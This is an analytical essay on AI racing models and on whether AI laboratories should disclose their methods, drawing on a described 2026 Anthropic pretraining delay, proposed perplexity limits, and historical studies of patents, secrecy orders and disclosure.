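One difference between the 2013 model and the two 2026 models is what developers learn about each other. In the 2013 model, teams learn how capable their rivals are but cannot respond to how careful those rivals are, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. In the 2026 models, a firm learns whether its rival is holding back and can respond, so restraint by one can lead to restraint by the other. All three models assume that a disaster harms everyone, so this assumption cannot explain why they disagree.

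The models also assume different prizes. In the 2013 model, only the first team to finish builds the AI, while in the newer models both firms keep earning money after they slow down. The newer assumption looks more like today's industry, in which several companies sell models of similar ability. But the older one could become more realistic if one company automated AI research and pulled permanently ahead. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating that research.

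The newer results depend on other assumptions too. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that stop cannot resume. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if they could, the threat of resuming could support an earlier stop, but could also keep a race going beyond the usual stopping point. They also consider a risk that remains after development ends, for instance because the finished technology is dangerous. In that case, firms respond to how fast the risk is growing, and a higher constant risk prolongs the race because it leaves firms less future profit to protect.

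None of these models by itself supports publishing training methods. In the 2026 models, a firm does not become more capable by seeing its rival's progress, but reading the rival's training method might make it more capable. That would shrink the leader's lead, and in the 2013 model halving a small lead halves the leader's safety level. Publication could also bring in more competitors. With μ = 2, *e* = 1 and all capabilities public, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. In contrast, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model of competing laboratories to argue that sharing every finding at once would remove the reason to race, though Gan treats monitoring as a separate policy.

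### Anthropic's delay

Two events in November 2026 give some idea of how these models apply to real laboratories. The first was a training delay at Anthropic. In September, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. On 30 November he announced in a second essay that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main passage. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies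 are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic slowed down first, without making its delay conditional on what its rivals did. In the 2026 models of racing, a developer can do this if it trusts its rivals enough or thinks the risk is high enough, but a company might also accept a short delay for its own security. Rivals learned of the delay within weeks, much sooner than if they had waited to see Anthropic's next AI model arrive late. However, they had only Anthropic's word for it, while a firm in *Racing to Ruin* receives proof that its rival has stopped. Amodei has proposed a remedy in his principles for legislation, which include embedded evaluators with access like that of employees, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

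The effect on the race was probably small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Gan's model suggests two reasons why a delay of weeks might postpone them by only days. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the laboratory works faster afterwards. And when one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow down by less. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on how much computing power they may use for capability research would extend this to 69 months.

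Anthropic also committed to waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own AI research, and Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modeled such waits with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In the forecast, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. These figures measure something different from the estimate of two to three days, but they too fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing would add.

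Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and resuming slowly if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race. *Racing to Ruin* excludes the option of resuming because every stop in its model is permanent.

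### Pachocki's pretraining metrics

In the same month, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gave metrics from the company's pretraining as a basis for common limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words or word fragments. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss that OpenAI forecast for GPT-4, since it equals *e* raised to the power of the loss when the loss uses natural logarithms.

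A laboratory can measure perplexity during pretraining, long before it releases the model. Sharing the figure could therefore shorten the hidden lag in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* while revealing little about the data or the training recipe. A common limit would matter as much as the figure itself, because rivals could then also see whether a competitor is keeping to it. Without a limit, they would learn mainly how close they are to each other, which can raise the danger in the 2013 model. The industry's existing agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, sets no such limit. Six AI and chip companies signed it in September 2026, and according to Gan it provides for safety controls and audits but does not restrict the pace of development.

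Perplexity would be an imperfect measure to limit. Scores are comparable only if the laboratories test on the same text, keep it out of their training data and calculate the scores the same way. Further training after pretraining can also make a model much more capable, so a laboratory could respect the limit and still race. And a laboratory could race in secret by no longer publishing its scores, or by publishing false ones, unless an outside evaluator could check them.

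## Exhibition records and surveys: when inventors chose secrecy over patents

The models of release and racing predict what would happen if a developer disclosed more or less, while historical records show what inventors chose to disclose. Inventors could publish an invention in a patent or keep it secret, and their choice seems to have depended mainly on how easily rivals could copy the invention. If companies still choose this way, a laboratory's secrecy about a method is weak evidence that it thinks the method is dangerous, because it would often keep the same method secret for profit alone.

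### Counting inventions that nobody patented

Economists usually measure invention by counting patents. These counts leave out inventions that were kept secret, so they cannot show how common secrecy was. A fall in patenting could mean that people invented less or kept more of their inventions secret.

The economic historian Petra Moser avoided this problem in *Why Don't Inventors Patent?* (2007) by using the catalogues of world's fairs, which list both patented and unpatented inventions. She recorded all 6,377 British and 550 American exhibits at the 1851 Crystal Palace fair in London, and American chemical exhibits at fairs in Philadelphia (1876), Chicago (1893) and San Francisco (1915). The published version, *Innovation without Patents* (2012), covers more than 8,000 exhibits.

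Only 11% of the British exhibits in 1851 had patents, and 15% of the American ones. Among British exhibits that won prizes for "novelty and usefulness", the share was about 15%. More recent inventions show a similar pattern. Techdirt's *Over 90% Of The Most Innovative Products From The Past Few Decades* describes a study in which 91% of about 3,000 winners of an annual technology award between 1977 and 2004 had no patent.

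The inventions at the fairs were not a random sample. Moser notes in *Patents and Innovation in Economic History* that selection committees admitted fewer than 30% of applicants. Inventors with secrets to protect may also have stayed away. Some exhibited without revealing their secrets. A Danish firm, for example, showed paper glazed by its new machine but left the machine at home. If other secretive inventors stayed away, the true share of inventions with patents was even lower than 11%.

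The British and American figures also come from different methods. British exhibitors declared their patents in the catalogue, and jurors checked the exhibits. For the Americans, Moser matched exhibitors' names with patent records and counted any related patent, even if it covered a slightly different invention. An invention without a patent was not necessarily secret, either. Iron producers in England's Cleveland district, for example, openly shared the details of their blast furnaces.

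### When a patent is worth its cost

Moser explains these choices with a simple rule. Suppose an inventor keeps a share θ_p of an invention's profits with a patent and a share θ_s with secrecy. The invention earns π a year, and a patent costs *C*. The patent lasts for *D* years, after reducing the weight of later years because people value distant profits less. The inventor should patent if

(θ_p − θ_s) × π × *D* ≥ *C*.

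The left side is the extra profit that the patent protects over its life. In 1851 a patent lasted 14 years in both countries. If each year's profit counts for 10% less than the year before, those 14 years are worth about 7.7 years of profit today. Now take two inventions that each earn $20,000 a year, and suppose that a patent would let either inventor keep 70% of the profits:

- **A sewing machine.** Rivals can buy one and copy it, so secrecy preserves only 20% of the profits. A patent adds 0.5 × $20,000 × 7.7 = $77,000.
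- **A dye.** Rivals cannot work out how to make it, so secrecy preserves 80%. A patent loses the inventor 0.1 × $20,000 × 7.7 = $15,400, even if the patent itself is free.

In 2000 dollars, official patent fees were up to $37,000 in Britain and $618 in the United States. At either price, the inventor of the sewing machine should patent it and the inventor of the dye should not.

The real fees provide a rough test of the rule. American patents cost about a sixtieth as much as British ones, and American courts were friendlier to patent holders, yet the American patenting rate was only four percentage points higher. Inventors in the two countries also patented in much the same industries. The cost of a patent therefore seems to have mattered much less than how well secrecy worked.

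The rule treats patents and secrecy as alternatives, though a company can patent one part of a product and hide another. It also ignores profits earned after a patent would have expired. Coca-Cola's inventor, for example, did not patent the recipe in 1886. A patent would have put it in the public domain by 1903, before most of the company's growth. Moser argues that such late profits rarely affect the decision, because inventors discount them heavily.

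### Chemicals, machinery and the periodic table

The largest differences were between industries. Moser's publications give different exact figures, so this comparison uses the 2012 article, whose results she reports in a later essay, *Patent Laws and Innovation* (Moser, 2012).

| Share of exhibits with patents | 2012 article | 2007 working paper |
|---|---|---|
| British chemicals, 1851 | under 5% | 5.1% |
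| British manufacturing machinery, 1851 | 20% | 29.8% |
| American chemicals, 1851 | 0% | 0% |
| American chemicals, 1876 | 5% | 2.2% |
| American chemicals, 1893 | 19% | 16% |
| American chemicals, 1915 | 20% | 18% |

The figures differ most for British machinery. Moser's 2017 slides, *Patents and Innovation in Economic History*, again give 29.8% for manufacturing machinery but 19.9% for agricultural machinery, so the lower figure may come from the wrong row. On either figure, British inventors patented machinery at least four times as often as chemicals. The gap was wider in the United States, at 44% for manufacturing machinery and zero for chemicals.

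Machines were much easier to copy than dyes. In 1850 Isaac Singer needed only 11 days to reverse engineer a competitor's sewing machine. The bright red that Asian dyers made from the madder plant took about 30 secret steps, and European dyers failed to match it for centuries, although they grew the plant themselves.

Industries differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone cannot prove that secrecy made the difference. A better test came when chemists learned to analyse each other's products. Advances such as August Kekulé's ring structure of benzene (1865) and Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table (1869) helped them work out what a substance contained and how to make it. If inventors had avoided patents because secrecy worked, they should then have started to patent chemicals. Machinery had always been easy to copy, so its patenting rate should have changed little.

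Moser found that the patented share of American chemical exhibits rose from zero in 1851 to 19% in 1893 (16% in the working paper), while the share for manufacturing machinery stayed between 44% and 49%. A general enthusiasm for patents is unlikely to explain the rise, since it should have raised the machinery share too.

The numbers are small, however. There were 32 American chemical exhibits in 1851 and 63 in 1893, so the difference between 16% and 19% is only two exhibits. Companies also grew from 15% of American chemical exhibitors in 1851 to 85% in 1915, and they may have been more willing to patent than individuals. Better chemistry could also have made patents more useful, since an inventor who knew a compound's structure could describe exactly what the patent covered, as Adolf von Baeyer did for synthetic indigo in 1881. In terms of the rule, θ_p may have risen while θ_s fell.

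### What inventors worked on, and where

The effectiveness of secrecy also influenced what people invented. In *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (2003), Moser compared countries with and without patent laws. In 1851, scientific instruments, which were hard to copy, made up a quarter of the exhibits from countries without patent laws and at most a seventh of those from countries with them. The Netherlands abolished patents in 1869, mainly because of a political victory for free trade. Food processing, where recipes were easy to hide, rose from 11% of Dutch exhibits in 1851 to 37% in 1876.

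Dutch margarine shows how well such a secret could hold. A French chemist who thought a patent protected him taught two manufacturers, Jurgens and van den Bergh, to make margarine. The manufacturers later fell out, and van den Bergh improved the taste and kept the improvement secret. Jurgens knew the original process and could buy van den Bergh's margarine in a shop, but could not reproduce it until 1905.

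Countries without patent laws still produced plenty of inventions. Switzerland, for example, sent 110 exhibits per million people to the 1851 fair, twice the average for all countries, and won an unusually large share of prizes. Moser found no evidence that patent laws increased the amount of invention, although Donges and Selgert (2021) found that exhibits increased after some German territories adopted Prussia's patent law.

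Patents may also have helped invention spread. In *Do Patents Weaken the Localization of Innovations?*, Moser (2011) examined the same shift in chemistry and found that American chemical invention became less geographically concentrated once inventors patented more. Her measure of concentration fell by more than 70% for chemicals after 1876, compared with about 25% for manufacturing machinery. Chemical production did not move in the same way, so new factories cannot explain the change. Moser suggests that inventors talk more freely about their ideas when patents protect them, which lets people elsewhere build on those ideas.

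But the advances that made it easier to copy chemicals also made it easier to invent them. A chemist in a new place could have learned from the periodic table without reading any patents, so the effect of patents is hard to separate from the effect of better science. Even if patents were responsible, a wider spread of AI research could mean more independent safety work, more dangerous models or both. World's fair records don't measure harm, so they can't show which effect was larger.

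### Products and processes

Two large surveys asked American companies how they protected their inventions. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial R&D* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports the Yale survey of 634 research laboratories in 1983. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports the Carnegie Mellon survey of 1,478 firms in 1994. According to Moser's summary, companies in most industries thought that secrecy and lead time (being first to sell a product) worked better than patents. By 1994, firms considered patents the most effective protection in only two of 33 industries, chemicals and pharmaceuticals. Chemical companies, which had once almost never patented their inventions, had come to rely on patents more than companies in nearly any other industry.

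Both surveys distinguished new products from new processes, meaning ways of making things. In the Yale survey, companies on average rated patents above secrecy for products but below it for processes. In the later Carnegie Mellon survey, companies rated secrecy above patents for both, and still rated patents less effective for processes than for products.

The reason is that a company has to hand over a product to sell it, but can use a process out of sight. This was true even of machinery. Singer's rival was selling its sewing machine, so Singer could take one apart. Thomas Hancock, an English rubber manufacturer, invented a machine in 1820 that recycled scraps of rubber, and used it only in his own factory. He hid it and swore his workers to secrecy. The secret lasted 12 years, after which competitors copied the machine almost at once.

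The surveys record what research managers believed, which may differ from what their companies did. They also covered mostly manufacturers, and were conducted long before companies sold access to language models. Still, they are a different kind of evidence from the exhibition records, and they support the same explanation.

### Which industry AI training resembles

Training an AI model is a process, and to a competitor it resembles dye-making before 1869. Even downloading the weights does not reveal how the model was trained, just as growing madder did not reveal how Asian dyers used it.

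Competitors can learn about other parts of an AI system by examining the product, as they could with a sewing machine. Open weights reveal the network's design, and customers can see features such as tools for editing text or connecting a model to other software. A laboratory can therefore expect to lose these advantages sooner than it would lose the advantage of a good method for preparing data.

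Moser's rule also suggests why a laboratory would rarely patent its training recipe. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can easily afford a patent, so the choice depends on whether a patent would protect more of the profit than secrecy does. It probably would not, because competitors could learn the recipe from the patent, and the company would struggle to prove that rivals had used it inside their own data centres. The most profitable recipes would then be the least attractive to patent, because the company would have more to lose by disclosing them.

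A few examples suggest that the patents laboratories hold fit this pattern. Google first applied for its US patent on the transformer in May 2017, a few weeks before its researchers published the design. The plan to publish ruled out secrecy, so a patent could only add protection. OpenAI's early patents, from 2024, include one on inserting text into a passage and one on connecting language models to outside software, both of which users can see at work. These examples cannot show how much the companies keep secret, for the same reason that patent counts cannot show how much nineteenth-century inventors kept secret.

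If patents protect little of what laboratories do, Moser's results on the direction of invention suggest that research will shift towards things that are easy to hide. For example, a company would have a commercial reason to prefer improving how it filters training data over improving its network design, which others could see if it released the weights. Nobody appears to have tested this for AI, and companies also choose research for many other reasons, such as what they expect to work.

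### What happens as copying gets easier

Better analysis made chemical secrets less valuable, and the same could happen to AI secrets. Distillation resembles making synthetic indigo, because a rival can get a similar product without the original recipe. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change employers. Swiss watchmakers in one valley worried enough about workers leaving with their knowledge that they agreed to take no apprentices between 1823 and 1840.

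Moser's rule predicts that inventors will patent more, and so disclose more, when secrecy protects less of their profit. This happened in chemistry within about 25 years of the periodic table's publication. But the prediction depends on patents working better than the secrecy they replace. A laboratory that can neither hide its method nor prove that a rival is using it could have little protection from either secrecy or patents.

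A company in that position might instead rely on lead time. It would have to release each model before its rivals caught up, and would have less reason to delay for safety testing. It could also show customers less, as the Danish firm did when it exhibited the paper without the machine. For example, it could limit how many outputs a customer may collect, or hide the reasoning a model writes before it answers. That would make distillation harder, but it would also hinder outside researchers, who use the same outputs to study how models go wrong.

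Under this rule, a company loses little by publishing a safety technique that earns it no money, and may gain some goodwill. It has more reason to hide one that customers will pay for and that it can apply out of sight during training, as is true of many dual-use methods. The rule counts only the inventor's profits, so it leaves out the accidents or misuse that other developers could have prevented with the same technique.

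## Natural experiments: what secrecy and disclosure did to later invention

When inventors choose which inventions to keep secret and which to patent, the two groups probably differ in other ways too, so comparing them cannot show how secrecy affected later work. Natural experiments avoid this problem because an outside event, such as a war or a new law, makes some inventions secret or public and leaves comparable ones unaffected.

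The main studies find that secrecy slows follow-on innovation and disclosure speeds it up, mostly by 8% to 30%. They count later patents, scientific papers or products, and none of them measures harm. Whether their estimates count for or against secrecy depends on the method. Slower follow-on work is bad for a safety technique, because fewer people improve it or find its flaws, but it may be the whole reason to keep a capability method secret.

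### The wartime secrecy orders

In July 1940, Congress allowed the US patent office to impose secrecy orders on any invention whose disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". The office issued about 11,200 of these orders during the Second World War, roughly one for every 25 applications. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) traces what happened to the inventions and the firms behind them.

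A patent examiner who thought an application mattered to national defence passed it to reviewers from four government agencies. If any one of them asked for secrecy, the office stopped examining the application and sent the applicant a secrecy order. The applicant could not disclose the invention or appeal the order, and from 1941 risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine for disobeying it, but could offer the invention to the government and seek payment later. The orders had no end date, and all four agencies had to agree before the office lifted one. In the peak years, the orders covered 71% of cryptography patents, 61% of radar patents, and 62% of patents on synthetic resins and rubber.

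On 30 November 1945, the patent office lifted almost all the remaining secrecy orders at once. Fewer than 800 were left at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy. Gross excludes the atomic bomb project's patents, which stayed secret much longer.

Because the orders ended together, the length of secrecy depended mainly on when the inventor had applied. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross uses this difference because directly comparing secret and public patents would misleadingly suggest that secrecy helped. Officials picked the more important inventions, so secret patents went on to receive over one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year.

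Gross instead compared secret patents with others from the same technical class and year, and checked whether the gap changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. As a further check, he used 13,131 patents that officials had reviewed for secrecy but left public. If the war had affected all sensitive technology, these patents should show the same pattern as the secret ones.

### Firms left the affected fields

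A firm could receive a secrecy order only if it applied for a patent, so firms with orders were bound to be busy patenting at the time. Gross therefore used a different comparison for firms. He compared their patenting before and after the war, according to the share of their wartime applications that officials had made secret. The table shows the estimated change in an owner's chance of patenting in a field if all of its wartime applications there were secret, rather than almost none.

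| Patent owners | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 points | −30 points | −25 points |
| Without a government research contract | −40 points | −38 points | −26 points |
| With a government research contract | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 points | −65 points | −40 points |

Most of the effect came from the owners with the highest shares of secret applications. Some stopped patenting altogether, especially those that had worked in only one field before the war.

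Gross thinks these firms cut their research rather than just hiding more of it. His argument is indirect. If firms had only switched to trade secrets, he would expect large firms to react most, but small firms did. He suggests the effect lasted after 1945 because changing direction a second time was expensive, or because Congress made the secrecy powers permanent in 1951.

A firm under a compulsory secrecy order could use its invention internally, but it could not license it, sell a product that revealed it or patent it to keep rivals out. Government contractors still had a paying customer, and their patenting did not clearly change, so lost profit could explain much of the retreat. An AI laboratory that chooses to hide a method gives up none of that profit, and usually hides the method to protect it. Gross's results for firms are therefore weak evidence that voluntary secrecy discourages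 a company from inventing.

They would be more relevant if a government ordered laboratories to keep their capability methods secret. Even then, the loss would probably be smaller than in the 1940s, because a laboratory could still sell access to models it trained with a secret method. The order would do more damage to a small company that invents training methods and licenses them to others, because it would have nothing left to sell.

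### Later inventors built on secret patents less often

Gross measured follow-on innovation by counting citations, which are a patent's references to earlier inventions. In this period, patent examiners added most citations while checking whether an invention was new. A citation therefore shows that somebody later worked on something similar, but not that the later inventor had read the earlier patent.

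The citation figures below are for owners without a government research contract. The delays are for all secret patents.

| Year of application | Extra delay before the patent appeared | Chance of any later citation, compared with secret patents from 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 years | – |
| 1941 | 2.3 years | +2.6 points |
| 1942 | 1.3 years | +4.8 points |
| 1943 | 0.8 years | +8.6 points |
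| 1944 | 0.4 years | +6.9 points |
| 1945 | 0.2 years | +12.9 points |

These differences already account for changes in ordinary patents of the same class and year. About 86% of patents in the sample received at least one citation, so the 12.9-point difference for 1945 is an increase of about 15%. The estimates for single years are imprecise, and only those for 1943 and 1945 are clearly different from zero. But the estimates mostly rise as the period of secrecy gets shorter, as we would expect if secrecy was the cause.

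The patents that officials reviewed but left public show no such trend. Owners' citations to their own earlier patents don't show it either, as expected, because a secrecy order did not hide an invention from its owner. Gross also found no sign that officials had become stricter about what they made secret. Stricter selection could have produced the same pattern by leaving only the best inventions in the later group.

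The main weakness is that the patent office printed citations only from February 1947, so the data omit follow-on inventions patented before then. Gross therefore repeated the test with words that first appeared in patent titles during the war. New words from secret patents filed in 1940 appeared in fewer later titles than other new words from that year, but those from secret patents filed in 1943 and 1944 did not. This supports the citation result, though fewer than 100 of the new words came from secret patents.

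Secrecy mostly affected whether a patent received one or two citations or none at all. Gross could not detect an effect on whether a patent became highly cited. One possible reason is that other people would have found the most important ideas anyway, in which case secrecy might do least to hold back the AI capability methods that matter most. Secrecy also reduced later invention for a few years without closing off whole lines of research. The difference in citations came mainly from patents filed three or four years after the original application and faded after that, a pattern Gross calls a "lost generation" of follow-on invention.

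For government contractors, he found no effect of secrecy on citations. Contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with others, especially military suppliers, and the oil industry had general permits for exchanging information. It may be possible to keep an invention from the public without slowing follow-on work, as long as the people best placed to do that work can see it. This is encouraging for proposals to share AI methods confidentially with auditors or other companies' safety teams. But the government was also paying the contractors to work on these problems, so they might have continued even if they had shared little.

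### Du Pont's catalogues and the words in print

Secrecy also seems to have kept products off the market. Gross studied Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer and the firm with the most secrecy orders. He searched five editions of its product catalogue, from 1938 to 1956, for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in patent titles during the war. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in an edition, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 there was no longer a clear difference between the two groups.

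This evidence comes from one company's catalogue, and Gross could not tell whether Du Pont had held back its own inventions or had been unable to buy other people's. Customers may also have found a substitute elsewhere.

The orders were meant to keep technology from the enemy, so Gross also checked whether the secrets had leaked into print. He tracked 1,143 new word stems, the common roots of related words, in other patents and in the books Google has scanned. New words of the period included "radar", "penicillin" and "semiconductor". Until 1945, words from secret patents spread no faster than other new words. Their use jumped in 1945 and stayed higher until at least 1955. In books, the extra rise was about twice the average frequency of all the new words he studied. Words from patents that officials had reviewed but left public showed no such jump in books.

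Gross concludes that the policy worked. The timing supports this, but the government also classified its own research during the war, so the patent orders may explain only part of the result. Books and patents also show only what the public knew, and foreign intelligence services may have known much more. A government that wanted to keep a capability method from a hostile state would worry mostly about spies, and Gross's test cannot measure what spies learned.

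### Opening patent libraries

The war made information harder to get, but the spread of patent libraries made it easier without changing anyone's patent rights. Before the internet, people had to visit the patent office's headquarters or one of these libraries to search full patents. There were only 20 such libraries in 1975, and over the next 22 years the patent office set out to open at least one in every state.

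*Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) compares areas around 45 new patent libraries with areas around 267 similar libraries, mostly in the same states, that held other government documents. Before the patent libraries opened, patenting had followed much the same path in both groups. In the five years after an opening, inventors within 15 miles filed 3.2 more patents a year per 100,000 residents, an increase of 18%. With other comparison groups, the increase ranged from 8% to 20%. The additional patents were not of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

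The result probably isn't explained by libraries joining the programme just as local industry was about to take off. Libraries had to apply, and librarians' reasons for doing so included the annual training trip to Washington. Honolulu and Big Rapids, Michigan, got patent libraries before San Francisco did. The increase was still about 13% when Furman and colleagues compared places that already had a patent library with places that would get one later. They also found no drop in patenting around the nearest libraries without patent collections, so the new libraries do not seem to have simply attracted inventors from nearby.

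The words in the new patents indicate what the inventors had learned. More than half of the increase came from patents with a word that was new to the area but already in use elsewhere in the country. The share rises to almost 80% when later patents that reused these words are included. There was no increase in patents with words that were new to American patents as a whole. The libraries helped people catch up with what others already knew, but there is no sign that they led to more completely new ideas.

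If publishing AI methods has a similar effect, it will do more to help other developers catch up than to advance the frontier. Helping them catch up is most of the benefit of publishing a safety technique, but publishing a capability method would spread that capability to more developers, which is proliferation.

Furman and colleagues give an example of how quickly a capable reader can act on a disclosure. By 1980 the drug company Pfizer had tested more than 2,000 compounds in search of a better antibiotic and was close to giving up. Its chemists then found a patent by the Yugoslav company Pliva for a molecule with the properties they wanted. They modified it slightly and applied for their own patent six months after Pliva's appeared. The drug became Zithromax, whose annual sales peaked at $2 billion. Pfizer already had the chemists, the laboratories and the money to run trials, and lacked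 only the idea, which put it in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". A well-funded AI company could be in the same position with a rival's training method. But Pliva earned money by licensing its patent to Pfizer, which a laboratory that simply published its method could not do.

### Publishing applications after 18 months

Another change let the public read about inventions sooner. The US patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted a patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventors Protection Act required the office to publish most applications after 18 months, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. Inventors could opt out if they did not seek patents abroad. Before the law passed, 26 Nobel laureates told the Senate that early publication would harm inventors and reduce the flow of new inventions.

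Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, studied 316,563 American applications whose inventors had also applied for a European patent on the same invention. The European office had always published applications after 18 months, so these "twins" show what might have happened without the law. They estimated that the law brought disclosure forward by about two years, which they reduced to about a year and a half in the 2023 version.

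American patents received 14.7% more citations over ten years after the change, and the first citations arrived about a quarter sooner. Some of that speed may be automatic, since unpublished patents are hard to cite. But total citations also rose. If inventors were simply citing everything more often, owners should also have cited their own patents more, but they did not do so significantly. The European twin was already public, so it is surprising that American publication had any effect. Hegde and colleagues' explanation is that inventors mostly search their own country's patents. The effect was larger when they used Japanese twins, which are harder for Americans to read.

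Inventors also seem to have duplicated each other's work less. Very similar patents became less similar, while more distant but related patents began to overlap more, and applicants abandoned fewer applications. Avoiding duplicated work would clearly benefit safety research, which has few people to spare, but it would also let competing laboratories make faster progress on capabilities for the same money.

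Firms whose patent applications became public about 16 months sooner than other firms' raised their research and development spending by 4%, so the Nobel laureates' fear did not come true, at least by this measure. But these firms expected patents, and the law let them claim royalties from anyone who used an invention between publication and the grant. A laboratory that gives its methods away has no such protection, so the result may not hold for it.

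Early publication can also help by announcing that an invention exists. Hegde and Luo (2018) found in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* that biomedical companies licensed inventions about 10 months sooner after the change, often shortly after publication. A laboratory could get some of this benefit without revealing a safety technique to everyone. For example, it could announce what the technique does and offer the details to other developers under a confidentiality agreement.

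The effect on citations was largest in fields where many applicants, presumably because they valued secrecy most, opted out of early publication. AI training would probably be such a field. If so, the 14.7% average may understate how much outsiders would gain from seeing laboratories' methods, though nobody has tested this.

### Celera's genes and gene patents

The cases above differ in whether people could easily find the information. In the race to sequence the human genome, people could find it but were not free to use it as they liked. The publicly funded Human Genome Project put each stretch of DNA online within a day of sequencing it. Celera, a private company, published its own draft in 2001. Anyone could view Celera's data, and academics could use it for non-commercial research, but users had to agree not to redistribute it, and companies had to negotiate a licence for any product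 based on it. These restrictions lasted two years at most, because the public project had sequenced the same genes by 2003, as everyone had known it would.

Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, identified 1,682 genes that Celera had held for some time, about 6% of the total. By 2009 these genes averaged 1.2 scientific publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered a diagnostic test for about 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

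Celera's genes may have been less promising to begin with, since the public project had reached them last. Williams therefore checked whether research on a gene increased once Celera's restrictions on it ended, and whether genes restricted for longer received less attention than those restricted briefly. Both comparisons suggested that the restrictions reduced later research and products, and she concluded that the reduction was about 20% to 30%.

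Celera may still have done more good than harm. Many observers thought its competition sped up the public project, and having the genome earlier was very valuable. Williams's estimate takes Celera's entry as given and covers only the effect of its restrictions, so it leaves out any such benefit. Similarly, if an AI company develops a safety technique because it expects to keep it to itself, forcing companies to publish could leave everyone with fewer techniques.

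Gene patents, by contrast, seem to have had no important effect, on average, on later research or products. In a later study, *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Sampat and Williams found evidence for this in two ways. They compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones, and they used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, which makes getting a patent partly a matter of luck.

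Anyone may read about a patented gene, but Celera's contracts restricted what people could do with its data. Together, the two studies suggest that restricting access holds back later work more than patenting does. They do not prove it, because the two kinds of control also differed in other ways. For example, patent owners may rarely have enforced their rights against researchers.

Celera's terms were closer to a restrictive licence on downloadable model weights than to a secret training recipe, since people could see the data but not freely share it or build products on it. Even that partial restriction, which applied for two years or less, seems to have had a lasting effect. A licence that limits how outsiders may use a model could therefore slow safety research even if it formally allows academic study.

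### Do inventors read patents?

Several legal scholars doubt that inventors learn much from patents. Benjamin Roin, whom Hegde and colleagues quote, wrote in 2005 that "patent disclosures play an insignificant role in promoting R&D spillovers", meaning the benefits that one firm's research brings to others. Jeanne Fromer, Alan Devlin and Mark Lemley have raised similar doubts. Lawyers have good reason to write patents that claim a lot and explain little. Engineers may avoid reading patents, because a court can punish a company more severely for infringing one it knew about. Inventors can often learn the same things from scientific papers, products or colleagues.

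Other evidence is more favourable to patents. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette found in 2012 that nanotechnology researchers do learn technical information from them. The patent libraries could hardly have had their effect if nobody read the patents. But that effect was concentrated in chemistry, where a patent shows the exact structure of a molecule. Furman and colleagues cite a survey in which inventors estimated that reading patents saved them 25 hours in chemistry but only three in electrical engineering. They accept that this gives the critics some support.

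The wartime study is less open to this objection because a secrecy order stopped the inventor from disclosing the invention in any way. Gross measured the effect of blocking all the usual ways of sharing an invention, including talks, papers and sales, so his result could hold even if no inventor had ever read a patent. For the same reason, it does not show that publishing patents alone would restore the lost inventions.

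The critics' arguments apply less to AI papers than to AI patents. A good research paper explains how to repeat the work, often with code, and reading it does not expose the reader to a larger penalty, as reading a patent can. But a laboratory can also publish impressive results without the details that made them possible. Such a paper would count as disclosure in a survey of publications, though other researchers would learn little more from it than from a badly written patent.

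### When slower invention is the aim

These results do not directly support publishing AI methods. Some of the inventions missing in the 15% difference between secret patents from 1940 and 1945 would have been better radar sets, which the Allies wanted and the Axis powers would have wanted too. A wartime government could reasonably accept losing some follow-on work at home to keep the enemy from getting the same benefit. It knew who the enemy was, and it could share secrets with its own suppliers.

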